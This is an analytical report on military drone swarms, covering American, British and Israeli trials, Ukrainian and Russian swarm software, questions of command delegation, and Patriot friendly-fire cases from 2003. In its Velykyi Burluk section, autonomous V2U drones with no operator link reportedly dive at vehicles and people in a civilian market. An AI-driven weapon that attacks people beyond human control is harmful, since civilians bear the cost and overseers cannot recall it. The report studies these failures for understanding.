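On 8 January 2026, five days before the competition opened, the Pentagon ran the first experiment in a related programme called Swarm Forge. It released a video of less than a minute and a half. One drone led three others, which carried warheads and struck three simulated tanks almost simultaneously. The American company Auterion supplied the Nemyx software.

Chip.pl, a Polish technology site, reports that the warheads were live and calls the test probably the first documented lethal attack in which one person controlled several drones. That claim depends on what counts as such an attack, since a Ukrainian company reportedly had its first success with one operator, a scout and two bombers in September 2025. Under Bates and Quick's stricter definition, in War on the Rocks, the American group would not be a swarm, because three drones followed a leader.

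Accounts differ on who chose the targets. The video's narrator says that the leader drone "will identify what needs to be hit", while Auterion told Breaking Defense that a human operator designated the targets and left the details to the software. Both could be true if the leader drone found the tanks and the operator confirmed them. The difference matters for command because in Auterion's version a person made three decisions about targets, while the narrator's wording would also fit a person who made only the decision to launch.

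Auterion's Nemyx runs as an application on every drone. The drones exchange messages and attack in order of priority, and if one goes down, another takes over its target. If they lose contact with the operator completely, each continues with the task it already has. When the link fails, older uncrewed aircraft also carry out actions that people approved beforehand, but Auterion chose to have its drones finish the attack.

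If drones flew home whenever they lost the link, an enemy with a jammer could stop every attack. But suppose jamming cuts the link ten seconds after the operator assigns the three tanks, and a truck full of prisoners then stops beside the second. Soldiers approaching that tank could hold their fire, but the operator cannot recall the drone, and it will hold off only if its designers programmed it to recognize that kind of problem. Jamming might also cut the links between the drones, in which case they would probably be unable to detect which of them had been lost or which target needed a replacement drone.

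Lorenz Meier runs Auterion, which sells the drones' software. He sees a "historic level of trust" in the Pentagon's decision to put live warheads on drones that no operator was controlling directly. The drones flew on a military range, where the organizers can keep everyone else away. The test is good evidence that one person can launch three coordinated strikes in seconds, but it doesn't show whether the same person could spot a bad target among thirty.

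Swarm Forge has since grown. *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative* (Jamison, 2026) reports that 133 companies applied for the second event, planned for 22 to 26 June at Camp Blanding in Florida. The Pentagon selected 25, some to demonstrate their systems and others to watch. Two special operations commands helped organize the event. Special forces are an easier test than ordinary infantry, as in RAND's Chinese examples.

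### Britain's eight aircraft

The British Army began field trials in May 2026 with a swarm of eight aircraft. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the defence ministry's research agency, had developed it with industry. BlueBear, owned by the Swedish company Saab, and the Disruptor Group, a set of British companies led by Applied Intuition, offered competing versions. The Army now has a test version that it can change as it learns, and the Experimentation and Trials Group, which tries out new equipment for the Army, has flown it for eight weeks.

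The published account does not give the name or rank of the swarm's commander. It describes the tasks only as "representative battlefield tasks" and gives intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance as its example of what the Army wants from swarms near the front. Dstl calls the trial successful but publishes no figures for how much the drones found, how often they failed or how many people ran them. Brigadier Kieran Sheldon of Army Headquarters says the trials have left the Army better informed about "true swarms".

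Giving the swarm to a trials group first is sensible, but it delays finding out how a commander would use it. Testers look for faults and can stop an exercise to fix them. A company commander who has been awake for two days would use the same eight aircraft differently, and would have to decide whether to keep them close or lend them to a neighbouring unit. The Army plans more trials in 2026 and 2027, which could place the swarm in a combat unit.

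The British Army's *Strength in swarms* (2026) describes a second British experiment, in which British, American and Australian troops spent three weeks near Copehill Down trying to make their swarms share information. The first two weeks were for preparation. In the third, the three countries took turns flying missions, and whatever a British swarm collected went to a British server, which passed it straight to the American and Australian servers. A drone pilot from the Irish Guards described feeding the software large numbers of pictures of battlefield objects so that it could learn to recognize them. The British Army has not said whether this experiment used the same eight aircraft.

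The project team compared a swarm's rules to the orders a soldier gets before going into action, which include limits on what the soldier may do. A key part of the experiment was getting three governments' forces to agree on those rules. Under mission command, a lieutenant can ask the company commander to relax a limit that makes no sense in the situation. Rules negotiated by three countries would be much harder to change during a battle, even if one of the armies wanted to leave more decisions to its junior officers.

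### Israel in 2021

In 2021, five years before the British trial, the Israel Defense Forces sent a drone swarm over Gaza to find Hamas groups that were firing rockets. The Straits Times calls it the first combat drone swarm and says it is unclear how the drones communicated with one another.

The article does not identify the unit that held the swarm or its level of command. It also omits the number of drones, the rank of the person who tasked them and who decided what to do once the drones had found a rocket team. The level of command is hard to infer from the mission, too. Rocket teams fire and leave quickly, which favours giving the drones to a company nearby, but a regional headquarters could also have run the search and passed each location to aircraft or artillery.

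The communication between the drones matters as much as the unit that used them. This was probably the first swarm in combat if the drones divided the search among themselves, but only a piloted group if the operators coordinated them. In both cases, an army with close experience of its opponent found a wartime use for such drones, but this doesn't support any conclusion about delegation.

### Where each force puts the swarm

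| Trial or operation | Size | Who held the drones | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge, United States, January 2026 | Four drones | One operator, unit and rank not given | Strike three simulated tanks |
| Project Flytrap, United States and allies, reported May 2026 | Tens of drones at a time | Soldiers in an exercise of nearly 1,000 people | Pin down an opposing force |
| British Army trial, from May 2026 | Eight aircraft | Experimentation and Trials Group | Battlefield tasks, with an emphasis on reconnaissance |
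| Gaza, Israel, 2021 | Not given | Not given | Find groups firing rockets |

Military Times' *No sound of silence* (2026) reports that American and allied soldiers fought each other with massed drones, jammers and defences against drones in the Project Flytrap exercise in Lithuania. A platoon sergeant, Tyler Harrington, led the work on how troops should respond when they hear drones coming. This is the clearest American example of a junior leader shaping tactics, but his work was on defending against drones, and it is unclear whether the attacking drones coordinated with each other or each had a pilot.

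American writers disagree about which level of command should control swarms. Xen and Creedican, in *We've Seen Autonomous Warfare and We're in Trouble*, would give every battalion 50 to 100 drones that it can use at once, and the means to find and destroy targets up to 300 kilometres away. One of the two is a special operations veteran who has fought alongside Ukrainian forces. Bolen (2025) proposes a "swarm maneuver group" at the operational level, the level of whole campaigns, to break up an enemy's defences with sustained attacks deep behind the front. A battalion commander might never control such a group, and would more likely be told that it was passing overhead.

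MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* describes Project Agincourt, a Pentagon initiative that is due to create an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star general by 1 October 2027. Decisions on what to buy would also move closer to frontline units, and the commanders responsible for regions such as Europe and the Pacific would each choose their own mix of drones.

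The existing cases do not show that these forces assign swarms to lower levels of command than China does. In China's Atlas system, one command vehicle controls 96 drones. The Western cases involve fewer drones, mostly controlled by testers or unnamed operators. A swarm's size and range probably explain its level of command better than national tradition does. Eight reconnaissance aircraft suit a company or battalion, but generals in any army would take an interest in drones that can hit a bridge 300 kilometres away.

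### Authority for small units, or generals at the controls

The way swarms work leads to two predictions about command. The first is that armies will have to let sergeants decide more, because a sergeant with a swarm can do what once took a headquarters. The second is that senior officers will be unable to resist interfering in the sergeant's decisions, because everyone on the network can see the drones' video and positions.

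One argument for the first prediction is that human attention is limited. RUSI's *One Operator, Many Platforms* argues that one-to-many control makes large numbers of drones usable because it gets round this limit. Generals have limited attention too. If a division had 30 swarms and its commander spent two minutes on each, each swarm would get instructions only once an hour. Enemy jamming is another argument, because a distant headquarters may lose contact with a swarm that a nearby unit can still reach. *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming*, a study of military thinking about robot swarms, finds that attempts to govern them move towards a less centralized and less direct form of command.

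American policy also uses the language of delegation. Military Times' *Jammed and confused* (2025) reports that in July 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave troops on the ground more authority to test and buy small drones. According to The Ritz Herald's *Project Agincourt Outlines Path for New Autonomous Warfare Command and Industry Role*, the project's leaders name its sergeants and its lead in AI as America's two great strengths, and promise to remove barriers to service members' initiative. All this concerns buying and adapting equipment, and a sergeant who can choose the drones may still need permission to use them against a village.

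The evidence for the second prediction is more concrete but also falls short of proof. From 26 September to 2 October 2026, the Florida National Guard and units of the Army, Navy and Marine Corps took part in an exercise called Drone Crucible 26.3. Executive Gov's *Florida National Guard Tests UAS, C2 at Drone Crucible 26.3* reports that a Guard team combined eight video feeds with soldiers' reports of positions and threats, and linked about 82 devices to its server. Staff at US Northern Command in Colorado and at another headquarters near Washington could watch the positions, the drones' flight data and the live video. They had most of what a general would need to direct a sergeant from a distant headquarters, but nobody reports that they gave the troops in Florida any orders, and sharing this information was one of the aims of the exercise.

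Swarms could make such interference easier, as they could make skip-echelon command easier in the PLA, because there would be no lieutenant between the senior commander and the drones to object or explain what the camera does not show. DIU wants controls that any service member can use without special training, so a general could use them too. A swarm that reports its position every second would also suit the taste for precision that Enloe sees in senior leaders.

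Headquarters may also get better at using the picture. In *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, Jensen expects smaller staffs that use AI to produce better options faster than today's large ones. This weakens the argument from the general's limited attention, because software could watch all 30 swarms and alert the general to the two that look interesting. Jensen also wants people ready to take over when the networks fail. Officers would be badly prepared for that if headquarters had always made every choice for them.

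*The Art of Swarming* (Jensen, 2026), a separate report published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington on 14 October 2026, bears less directly on the dispute. Jensen argues that cheap sensors and long-range weapons have made massing troops deadly, and that swarms can restore the ability to attack if forces have a clear operational concept for using them. He explores how American forces might use swarms in Kaliningrad, the Baltics and the South China Sea. Planning on that scale belongs to senior headquarters, but a clear concept is compatible with either prediction. Captains who know what the swarm is for can act alone with more confidence, but the concept could also become a detailed timetable that nobody below a general may change.

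Both predictions may also fail to account for who makes some of the decisions. Small Wars Journal's *The drone is not the weapon. The software commanding it is* (2026) summarizes an argument by the analysts Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande that software which combines sensor data, assigns targets and times the attacks of hundreds of drones is already selecting and engaging targets in practice. If they are right, discretion moves to whoever sets that software's priorities and permissions, much as it would in the PLA. A headquarters could restrict every sergeant in a division by changing one setting, and the sergeants might still feel free because nobody would be interrupting them by radio.

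Micromanagement seems the more likely outcome in a crisis or a small war, where communications work, few swarms are flying and one mistake could embarrass a government. In a large war with heavy jamming and dozens of swarms in the air, senior officers would have neither the attention nor the bandwidth to control them all, so small units would get the authority, prepared for it or not. The danger is that peacetime exercises resemble the first situation, so sergeants train under a general's supervision, which they would not have in a large war.

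An army could use exercises to test whether it is delegating. An orchestrator receives every order to the swarm, so it could also record who sent each one. The army could then count how often someone above the company commander changed a swarm's task, and how often the people on the spot had asked for the change. It could also cut the link to headquarters without warning and see whether the company commander gives the swarm a new task or waits for the link to come back.

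## Ukraine and Russia: swarm software at the front

Ukrainian and Russian forces both use early swarm software despite each other's jamming. They usually fly fewer than ten drones in a group. Many of the published figures come from the companies that sell the software. Ukrainian makers say that a person still approves every attack. With one Russian drone, the V2U, operators apparently no longer have the chance to approve attacks.

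### One scout and two bombers

Ukraine's best-documented swarm software comes from a local company, Swarmer. To Vima's *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield*, a licensed copy of a Wall Street Journal report from September 2025, describes how one Ukrainian officer's unit uses it. The unit typically attacks a Russian trench with three drones, a scout and two bombers:

1. The operator gives the drones an area to search and the command to attack an enemy position when they spot one.
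2. The scout searches the area, identifies a position and maps a route to it.
3. The two bombers follow the route.
4. The drones settle among themselves which bomber releases its load first, and when. If one of them runs low on battery, they change the plan.

According to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (2025), the bombers are large quadcopters that can drop 25 small bombs or grenades along a trench line. In Scharre's terms, the scout works as a lead drone, and the choice of which bomber drops first is a small example of consensus.

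Swarmer says that a human ultimately decides whether to pull the trigger, but the officer does not make clear when this happens. The operator may approve an area and a kind of target before the scout has found anything, or may wait for the scout's video and approve that particular trench. Fink and Westlake (2026), who develop such systems, describe the stricter arrangement in *NATO Drones*, in which the operator studies what the drones have collected, confirms the target and then decides. The officer's description fits the looser arrangement at least as well. If the Russians have just left the trench and wounded men are now sheltering in it, the operator can notice only by looking before giving the command.

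### Three people instead of nine

The officer said that these missions take a planner, a drone operator and a navigator, and that they would take nine people without the software. He did not break down the nine, but three drones with a crew of three each would give that number. If so, all three jobs remain, but the software lets one person do each job for three drones instead of one.

This matters to Ukraine, which has far fewer soldiers than Russia, and the officer said it frees people for other work. But his figure covers only the people who run the mission. The Straits Times reports that even the smallest drone can need up to six people to control and maintain it, unless it follows a pre-programmed path. RUSI adds that each Ukrainian operator relies on drivers and specialists in communications, bomb assembly, electronic warfare and engineering. Swarm software replaces none of these support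 staff. If a unit has nine people flying three drones and another nine driving, repairing and building bombs, cutting the flight crew by two-thirds, to three, shrinks the whole unit by only a third, from 18 people to 12.

In combat, the officer usually flies three drones at a time, and he said that other units had used as many as eight. Serhii Kupriienko, chief executive of Swarmer, which makes the software, said that the company had tested it with up to 25 drones, and in 2025 it was preparing a test with more than 100.

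Fink and Westlake give a much higher figure of more than 100,000 combat missions in Ukraine since April 2024, or about 110 a day. However, they write that Swarmer's software "supported" these missions, a term that could cover a single drone using it to navigate. The officer's unit had used the software a little over a hundred times by September 2025. Ukrainian forces first used it about a year earlier, to lay mines, so the Straits Times's September date for Swarmer's first success is probably when the press learned of it.

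Radio links help explain why combat groups stay small. At one stage, the officer said, the drones were exchanging so much information that they overloaded the network. If every drone exchanges messages with every other, a group of *n* drones has

links = n × (n − 1) ÷ 2

If every drone communicates with every other, three drones need 3 links, eight need 28, 25 need 300, and a hundred need 4,950. Engineers can reduce the traffic by having drones communicate only with their neighbours or send less data, but then each drone has less information about the rest. Some Ukrainian analysts told the Straits Times that mature swarms of tens of drones were two or three years away, largely because of this problem. Cost is another obstacle, because the software makes each drone more expensive and Ukraine loses drones in enormous numbers.

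### Pasika's waiting drones

Sine Engineering, a company in Lviv, leaves more of the targeting to people. Its system, Pasika ("apiary"), works with first-person-view drones, small attack drones that a pilot normally steers by watching video from the nose. The drones navigate on their own to an area that people have chosen and circle there, communicating with one another by radio. According to Resilience Media, the software keeps them moving as one group during the flight. The drones strike only when the operator has identified targets and orders the attack.

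An operator with the 11th Brigade of Ukraine's National Guard, who uses the call sign Samosud, told the Straits Times that Pasika had been highly effective against massed Russian assaults, which might have been too fast to stop with individual drones. He gave no figures, but the claim is plausible. If, for example, a drone takes six minutes to arrive from its launch point and the attackers cross the open ground in eight, an operator who waits for each drone to strike before launching the next gets only one there in time. With six drones already circling, he can order six strikes as fast as he can pick six targets. But circling drains their batteries, so someone has to judge when an assault is likely enough to launch them.

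Sine also makes a radio module that lets a drone find its position without GPS. According to Aeronaut, the module exchanges signals with a ground station and two beacons at known locations, and measures how long the signals take. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a microsecond, so a signal that takes 40 microseconds to go out and back has covered 12 kilometres, and the beacon is 6 kilometres away. Three such distances give the drone's position on a map. The module can also switch between frequency bands when the enemy jams one.

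In an interview that the French aerospace network NAE excerpted, Sine's engineers said they were close to making swarms work at the front but still needed operators, "and a lot of them".

### Permission to strike

A crew with drones already in the air gains little if it has to wait for headquarters. Ukraine deals with this partly through Delta, its shared battlefield software, and partly by having superiors give authority in advance.

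The process starts with people watching live video from reconnaissance drones. CEPA's *Ukraine’s Nerds Join Rambos to Repel Russia* describes a drone unit whose operators do this from behind the front, marking the coordinates of Russian positions and picking out places where soldiers might be hiding. Once a target is in Delta, other units can see it too. Under the rule that DroneXL relays from PLA Daily, a unit can use its delegated authority to strike a target in its own area. That account comes from Chinese officers studying a foreign army, so it is rather indirect, and practice may differ between Ukrainian brigades.

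Delta provides a shared picture of the battlefield, but a person still authorizes strikes, and an army using it could require a brigade commander to approve every one. In Ukraine, the superior decides who covers which area and what they may attack there. The people on the spot decide whether an object is a howitzer or a tractor, whether it is worth a drone, and which of two targets to hit first. They also judge whether a report is recent enough to act on. Fink and Westlake write that Ukrainian forces have developed practical thresholds for how reliable information must be, and that many of these are specific to a single unit, system or type of mission, which suggests that people close to the fighting worked many of them out for themselves.

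Delta also lets commanders see more of what the crews do. The defence ministry has added a service called Mission Control, in which each crew records its type of drone, launch location, route and task, according to Digital State UA's *Ukraine Launches Mission Control*. Commanders can then see all drone crews in real time, NextGen Defense reports. The official aim is to spare soldiers from writing reports by hand, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine launches Mission Control drone system to digitize battlefield*. Commanders could also use this view to interfere, like the headquarters that watched the Florida exercise.

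### The V2U's painted wings

Russia's V2U is a propeller-driven attack drone that takes off from a catapult and carries a warhead of about 3 kilograms. Its first known combat use was in February 2025, in Ukraine's Sumy region, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). By mid-May, Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist who examines captured drones, estimated that Russia was using 30 to 50 a day.

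The V2U can navigate without GPS. It compares its camera images with stored images of the ground, and it may also use a downward-facing laser to match the terrain's elevation to a map. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine’s best weapons* reports that it can search up to 60 kilometres behind the front for tanks, rocket launchers, air defences and other vehicles that match pre-loaded pictures.

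V2Us often fly in groups, with wings of different colours. The Straits Times describes the colours as an order of attack. A red drone, for example, might attack the most important target and an orange one the next. If the orange drone detects that the red one has missed, it attacks the most important target instead. The order and the rule for changing it are programmed in advance, while software finds the targets in flight.

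Suppose red, orange, yellow and green drones find a rocket launcher, a radar vehicle and two trucks, in that order of importance. Smoke hides red from orange before red dives. Unlike soldiers, the drones cannot shout to one another, so orange cannot tell whether red has hit, missed or is still circling, and it attacks the launcher. Yellow chooses its target based on orange's position in the order, and green based on yellow's, so they also move up one target, to the radar vehicle and the first truck. Red then comes out of the smoke and dives at the launcher as planned. Two drones have now attacked the launcher, and the last truck drives away.

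The colours are visible in photographs of recovered wings, but their purpose is less certain. Beskrestnov thinks they help the drones recognize each other and stay in formation. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* says visual coordination is inferred from observed behaviour and cannot be confirmed. Ukraine's military intelligence directorate published details of the V2U's parts but did not say whether the drones work together. The rule about which drone attacks next is therefore plausible, but less certain than the drone's ability to navigate and search alone.

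CSIS also reports that when air defences shoot down a drone, the others treat the loss as a sign of danger, take evasive action and regroup. The drones fly at staggered heights, apparently to keep each other in view.

### The attack at Velykyi Burluk

On 24 May 2025 Beskrestnov reported that seven V2Us had circled above Velykyi Burluk, a village in the Kharkiv region, and then dived at a cluster of vehicles beside a parcel office and at people in a nearby market. According to CSIS, the drones had left a planned mission after detecting the vehicles.

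If that is right, there are at least two explanations. The software may have failed to tell civilian vehicles from military ones, or its developers may have wanted it to attack civilian vehicles because soldiers on both sides use them all the time. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* points out that an armoured vehicle is fairly easy to recognize, but a car near the front looks the same whether it carries soldiers or a family, unless someone has seen who got in. A person can wait and watch for that, but a drone with a few minutes of battery left and a camera image that matches its library will not wait unless its designers programmed it to.

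An operator might have been able to intervene in the May incident. Early V2Us carried a mobile network modem that let an operator fly the drone by hand, and CSIS reports that Ukrainians still found modems in drones from June and July 2025. Drones from October and November had no modem or other external link, so neither side's jammers have a signal to block. People are outside the loop once these later drones are in the air, because no Russian officer can call them back.

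In July 2026 Colonel Ivan Pavlenko, the Ukrainian armed forces' chief of electronic and cyber warfare, told Rozouvan, in *Still significant limits on UAV swarms*, that Russian forces had not yet achieved swarming. He defined it as software that coordinates several drones in a strike without an operator, and said that such software was "not combat proven yet". V2Us that chose the market together would meet his definition, so he and CSIS seem to disagree about the facts. Most of his remarks concern long-range attacks, which may explain part of the difference. The missing modem is good evidence that the later V2U flies and attacks on its own, but much weaker evidence that seven of them can act as a group.

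### Russian commanders and their drone units

According to CSIS, the V2U's modem was removed because jamming cannot stop a drone that needs no signal. The drone would also suit an army that does not trust its junior officers, as foreign analysts say of China's swarms, but CSIS's explanation is simpler.

Russian commanders adapted slowly to drones. According to CSIS, many had formed their ideas in earlier wars, and officers who saw the need for change had to push for it without support and sometimes against resistance. Volunteers filled much of the gap. Project Archangel, which the businessman Mikhail Filippov founded in 2022, opened training centres in about 20 Russian cities and in occupied Ukraine. Its courses usually lasted two or three months, while some contract soldiers reached the front after a total of three weeks of training.

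New drones also often came from outside the official system. Civilians built the cheap Molniya attack drone in garages, and the state paid for mass production once it had worked in combat. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* mentions freelance Russians who used an American company's AI model while working on software for an attack-drone swarm. Large state-linked developers have done worse. Kronshtadt, a drone maker that depends on government contracts, announced in 2021 that its planned Grom aircraft would direct up to ten small drones. CSIS found no evidence that it ever fielded such a swarm, and by August 2025 industry observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy.

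In August 2024 the Russian defence ministry brought some of the volunteers' methods under central control by creating Rubicon, a drone unit whose members fight and teach. It absorbed experienced volunteer formations, and its instructors travel to sectors of the front to set up local drone schools. Ukrainian units then noticed abrupt changes in Russian tactics. Rubicon's crews targeted the supplies, antennas and satellite terminals that Ukrainian drone teams depend on. ISW's *Russian Drone Innovations are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction* (2025) says Russia's changed drone tactics gave it important advantages and helped it advance on key towns.

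CSIS attributes Rubicon's success mainly to its training. Rubicon's hand-picked operators quickly pass on what they learn, which makes the unit closer to mission command than the V2U is, but it is weak evidence of what an ordinary Russian lieutenant is allowed to decide. Ukraine also concentrates its experts. RUSI notes that Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces are often described as less than 5 percent of the force, and Russia established a branch with the same name in 2025. It is therefore too simple to say that Ukraine delegates decisions and Russia does not.

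### Swarms and mass launches

Both sides also launch far larger groups of drones than a scout and two bombers, and these look more like the popular idea of a swarm. On 1 June 2025, in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine attacked Russian bomber bases with 117 quadcopters that it had hidden in sheds on trucks. The drones had software to assist with flight and image recognition, but Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work* reports that Ukrainian operators piloted them remotely, so they were a large piloted group rather than an autonomous swarm.

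Russia regularly sends waves of long-range drones and missiles at Ukrainian cities. Pavlenko said that it tries to launch hundreds of drones at once, but they do not arrive together after flying 200 kilometres, which gives the defenders time to react. A drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour covers that distance in 67 minutes, and one that is only 5 percent slower arrives three and a half minutes later. In a swarm, the faster drones could slow down to arrive with the others. RUSI cites evidence that Russian salvos of hundreds of drones are less efficient than smaller ones, and attributes this to a lack of software for planning the large salvos.

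Russian military commentators described an attack on 13 March 2026 in which 300 to 400 Ukrainian drones struck over a narrow front to a depth of 20 kilometres, followed by a rapid Ukrainian advance. The Straits Times says swarms may have played a role, but the number of drones alone does not show this, since a few hundred pilots following a well-planned schedule could have carried out the same attack.

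Manufacturers' demonstrations are a separate category. www1.ru (2026) reported in March that a Russian company had tested three Supercam drones on a range. The drones searched an area together, recognized a mock armoured vehicle and attacked it after an operator confirmed the target. One drone held back to record the result, then attacked as well.

| Case | Drones | Who gives the figure | What people decided |
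|---|---|---|---|
| Swarmer in combat | Usually 3, up to 8 | Ukrainian officer, in To Vima | Search area and command to attack |
| Swarmer in tests | Up to 25 | The company, in To Vima | Not given |
| V2U groups | 2 to 7 | Ukrainian specialist, in Long War Journal | What the software looks for; possibly little after launch |
| Supercam range test | 3 | The maker, in www1.ru | Whether to strike the target found |
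| Operation Spiderweb | 117 | Scientific American | The flight itself, by remote piloting |
| Attack of 13 March 2026 | 300 to 400 | Russian commentators, in The Straits Times | Unknown |

No confirmed swarm in this war has had more than eight drones. This helps reconcile Swarmer's claims with RUSI's view that nobody has used swarms there on a meaningful scale. Thousands of three-drone missions can be useful even if none involves a swarm of hundreds.

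### Fewer pilots, and the same decisions

Ukraine's software has clearly reduced the need for pilots, but the evidence that it has reduced the need for junior leaders is much weaker. Swarmer's missions still have a planner, Pasika's drones circle until someone picks targets, and Delta's rule is useful only if someone in the unit is fit to hold the authority. In these cases, the software took over steering, spacing, routes and the timing of release.

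Using fewer crews for the same number of drones also means fewer junior leaders. If one crew replaces three that each had a mission planner, two of those planners can do other work. But the remaining planner's decisions matter more, because a bad choice of search area now sends three drones to the wrong place instead of one.

The V2U goes further, since the version without a modem leaves nothing for a leader to do between launch and attack, and Russia has not shown that the software can do the leader's job. It may work well enough against rocket launchers and radars far behind the front. Calibre Defence doubts that such targets often appear closer in, because both armies keep most of their armoured vehicles away from the front line and move about in civilian cars and vans. The drones must then tell which cars and vans carry soldiers, the kind of choice that the drones at Velykyi Burluk appear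 to have got wrong.

### How quickly people and software changed

Ukraine has been hunting Russian supply trucks up to 200 kilometres behind the front with drones that include the American-made Hornet, whose software can flag objects for an operator to choose from. Russian crews responded by painting their trucks with bold zebra stripes. Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas, told RFE/RL that a person can easily see through the disguise, but the software may not recognise the trucks because they no longer resemble the images it was trained on. Engineers would have to retrain it on thousands of images of striped trucks, and the Russians could then change the pattern. A truck with black-and-white swirls had already appeared.

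Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology initiative, said that Ukraine was continuously adapting too, but declined to give details. It also said that a human always authorizes a strike. If so, the operator can often correct for the paint before the engineers do, as long as the software still flags the truck.

The V2U shows how fast designers can react when they control the whole drone. It first appeared in combat in February 2025. Because jamming did little against it, Ukraine had to shoot it down, partly with small interceptor drones, and by June Beskrestnov reported that the Russians were training it to dodge them. *New AI-powered reconnaissance drone spotted on battlefield* (Hubina, 2025) reports that a reconnaissance version appeared on every part of the front in August. By autumn, the drone no longer had a modem. Each change took months, which is quick for an aircraft but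 much slower than painting, which takes an afternoon.

Removing the modem may also slow improvements to the V2U's software. Beskrestnov assumed that Russia was flying so many V2Us to train the software, and Calibre Defence noted that this would work only if the developers got the drones or their data back. Developers learn very little from an attack drone that explodes without transmitting anything. The reconnaissance version lands by parachute, so they could recover its pictures.

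ISW's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* explains that adding AI to a drone takes longer than most changes because it requires new algorithms, a lot of computing power and data, and long testing in different conditions. Swarmer's overloaded network was a problem of this kind, and a crew could not fix it by flying differently.

Armies can adapt more slowly than painters or programmers. According to Espreso, Ukrainian developers tested drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, and so cannot be jammed, months before Russia began to mass-produce them, but Russia scaled them up quickly. Engineers can copy a retrained program to every new drone, but Rubicon's instructors had to take their lessons from one sector to the next, and the academy that Russia plans for its drone officers may not open before 2027.

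## Accidents and failed tests: how reliable designed behaviour has been

The developers of the V2U drones have not explained why the drones attacked a market at Velykyi Burluk, so outsiders can mostly only guess. Two American cases offer much better evidence of how designed behaviour fails. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, and British and American investigators reconstructed what happened. In 2025, some of the autonomous boats the US Navy was testing off California stalled, collided or ran out of control.

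In both cases, software applied rules that people had set earlier to circumstances those people had not expected, and the people on the spot had very little time to intervene. Neither case involves an aerial swarm, though. A Patriot battery is a radar with missile launchers on the ground, and a boat that breaks down can float while engineers work on it.

### The Tornado

A Patriot battery's computer sorts the objects on its radar into types, such as aircraft and ballistic missiles. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two ways of running the battery. In semi-automatic mode an operator has to authorize each launch, and in automatic mode the computer launches unless an operator stops it. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s.

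At 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes the sequence of events. The crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its radar picked up the aircraft, which had just begun its descent. The crew's main job was to protect ground troops, but it could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. The computer identified these missiles by their flight profile and by their failure to answer an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, to which friendly aircraft automatically reply with a code. The descending Tornado fitted the profile and did not reply, so the crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them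 and fired.

The software had applied its criteria correctly, but the criteria were very broad because the people who set them had based them on the many kinds of anti-radiation missile available worldwide. The British board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

The crew had about a minute to decide. The board's findings give a fair idea of what they could have checked in that time.

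| Check | Could the crew make it? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted IFF | Yes, and the battery did | No reply, because the Tornado's equipment had a fault |
| Unencrypted IFF | No, the battery did not have the codes loaded | Uncertain, since a power failure in the Tornado could have silenced this too |
| The battalion's wider picture of the airspace | Only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery | A friendly aircraft with broken IFF |
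| Waiting | Yes, for part of the minute | A new classification as the Tornado changed its path |

Waiting was the simplest of these, and the board thought it would probably have saved the aircraft. It was also the most frightening, because a crew that waits for a real anti-radiation missile may die. The Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats and included little on false alarms.

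The battery was also unusually isolated because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The board thought the battery's crew would have been more likely to recognize the Tornado if they had known more about the traffic around them. The Tornado's IFF had probably lost power without triggering a cockpit warning, so the airmen did not know to follow the procedure for a failed IFF.

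*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's inquiry attributed the misidentification to the failed IFF and found that the crew had followed existing procedures. The British board agreed that the crew had complied with the rules, but it counted the rules among eight contributory factors, five of which concerned the battery's software, rules, training, isolation or IFF procedures. The British explanation seems more useful, because aircraft equipment will always fail occasionally and the battery had no good way of coping when it did.

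### An order to get ready

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a further check before any launch. According to Hawley, they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the computer could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. This precaution was in force when a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 in April.

In Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference produced a false track that the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant that the batteries should prepare, but he either did not know or had forgotten that they were in automatic mode, and the first launcher to become available fired. The interceptor used its own seeker for the last part of the flight, and the seeker found the F/A-18.

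The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports a different official conclusion, that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the aircraft itself for an Iraqi missile. The accounts disagree about what was on the radar, but in both, several people accepted a wrong classification, so adding people to the decision provided little extra check.

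The tactical director's order is a small example of an order having an effect its giver did not intend. A lieutenant told to "get ready" would not open fire, but the computer had no record of why the director wanted the launchers ready, and its rule was to use any launcher that was ready. An Army board later recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley considers that unfair because the board judged with hindsight and the crews had done what the Army taught them.

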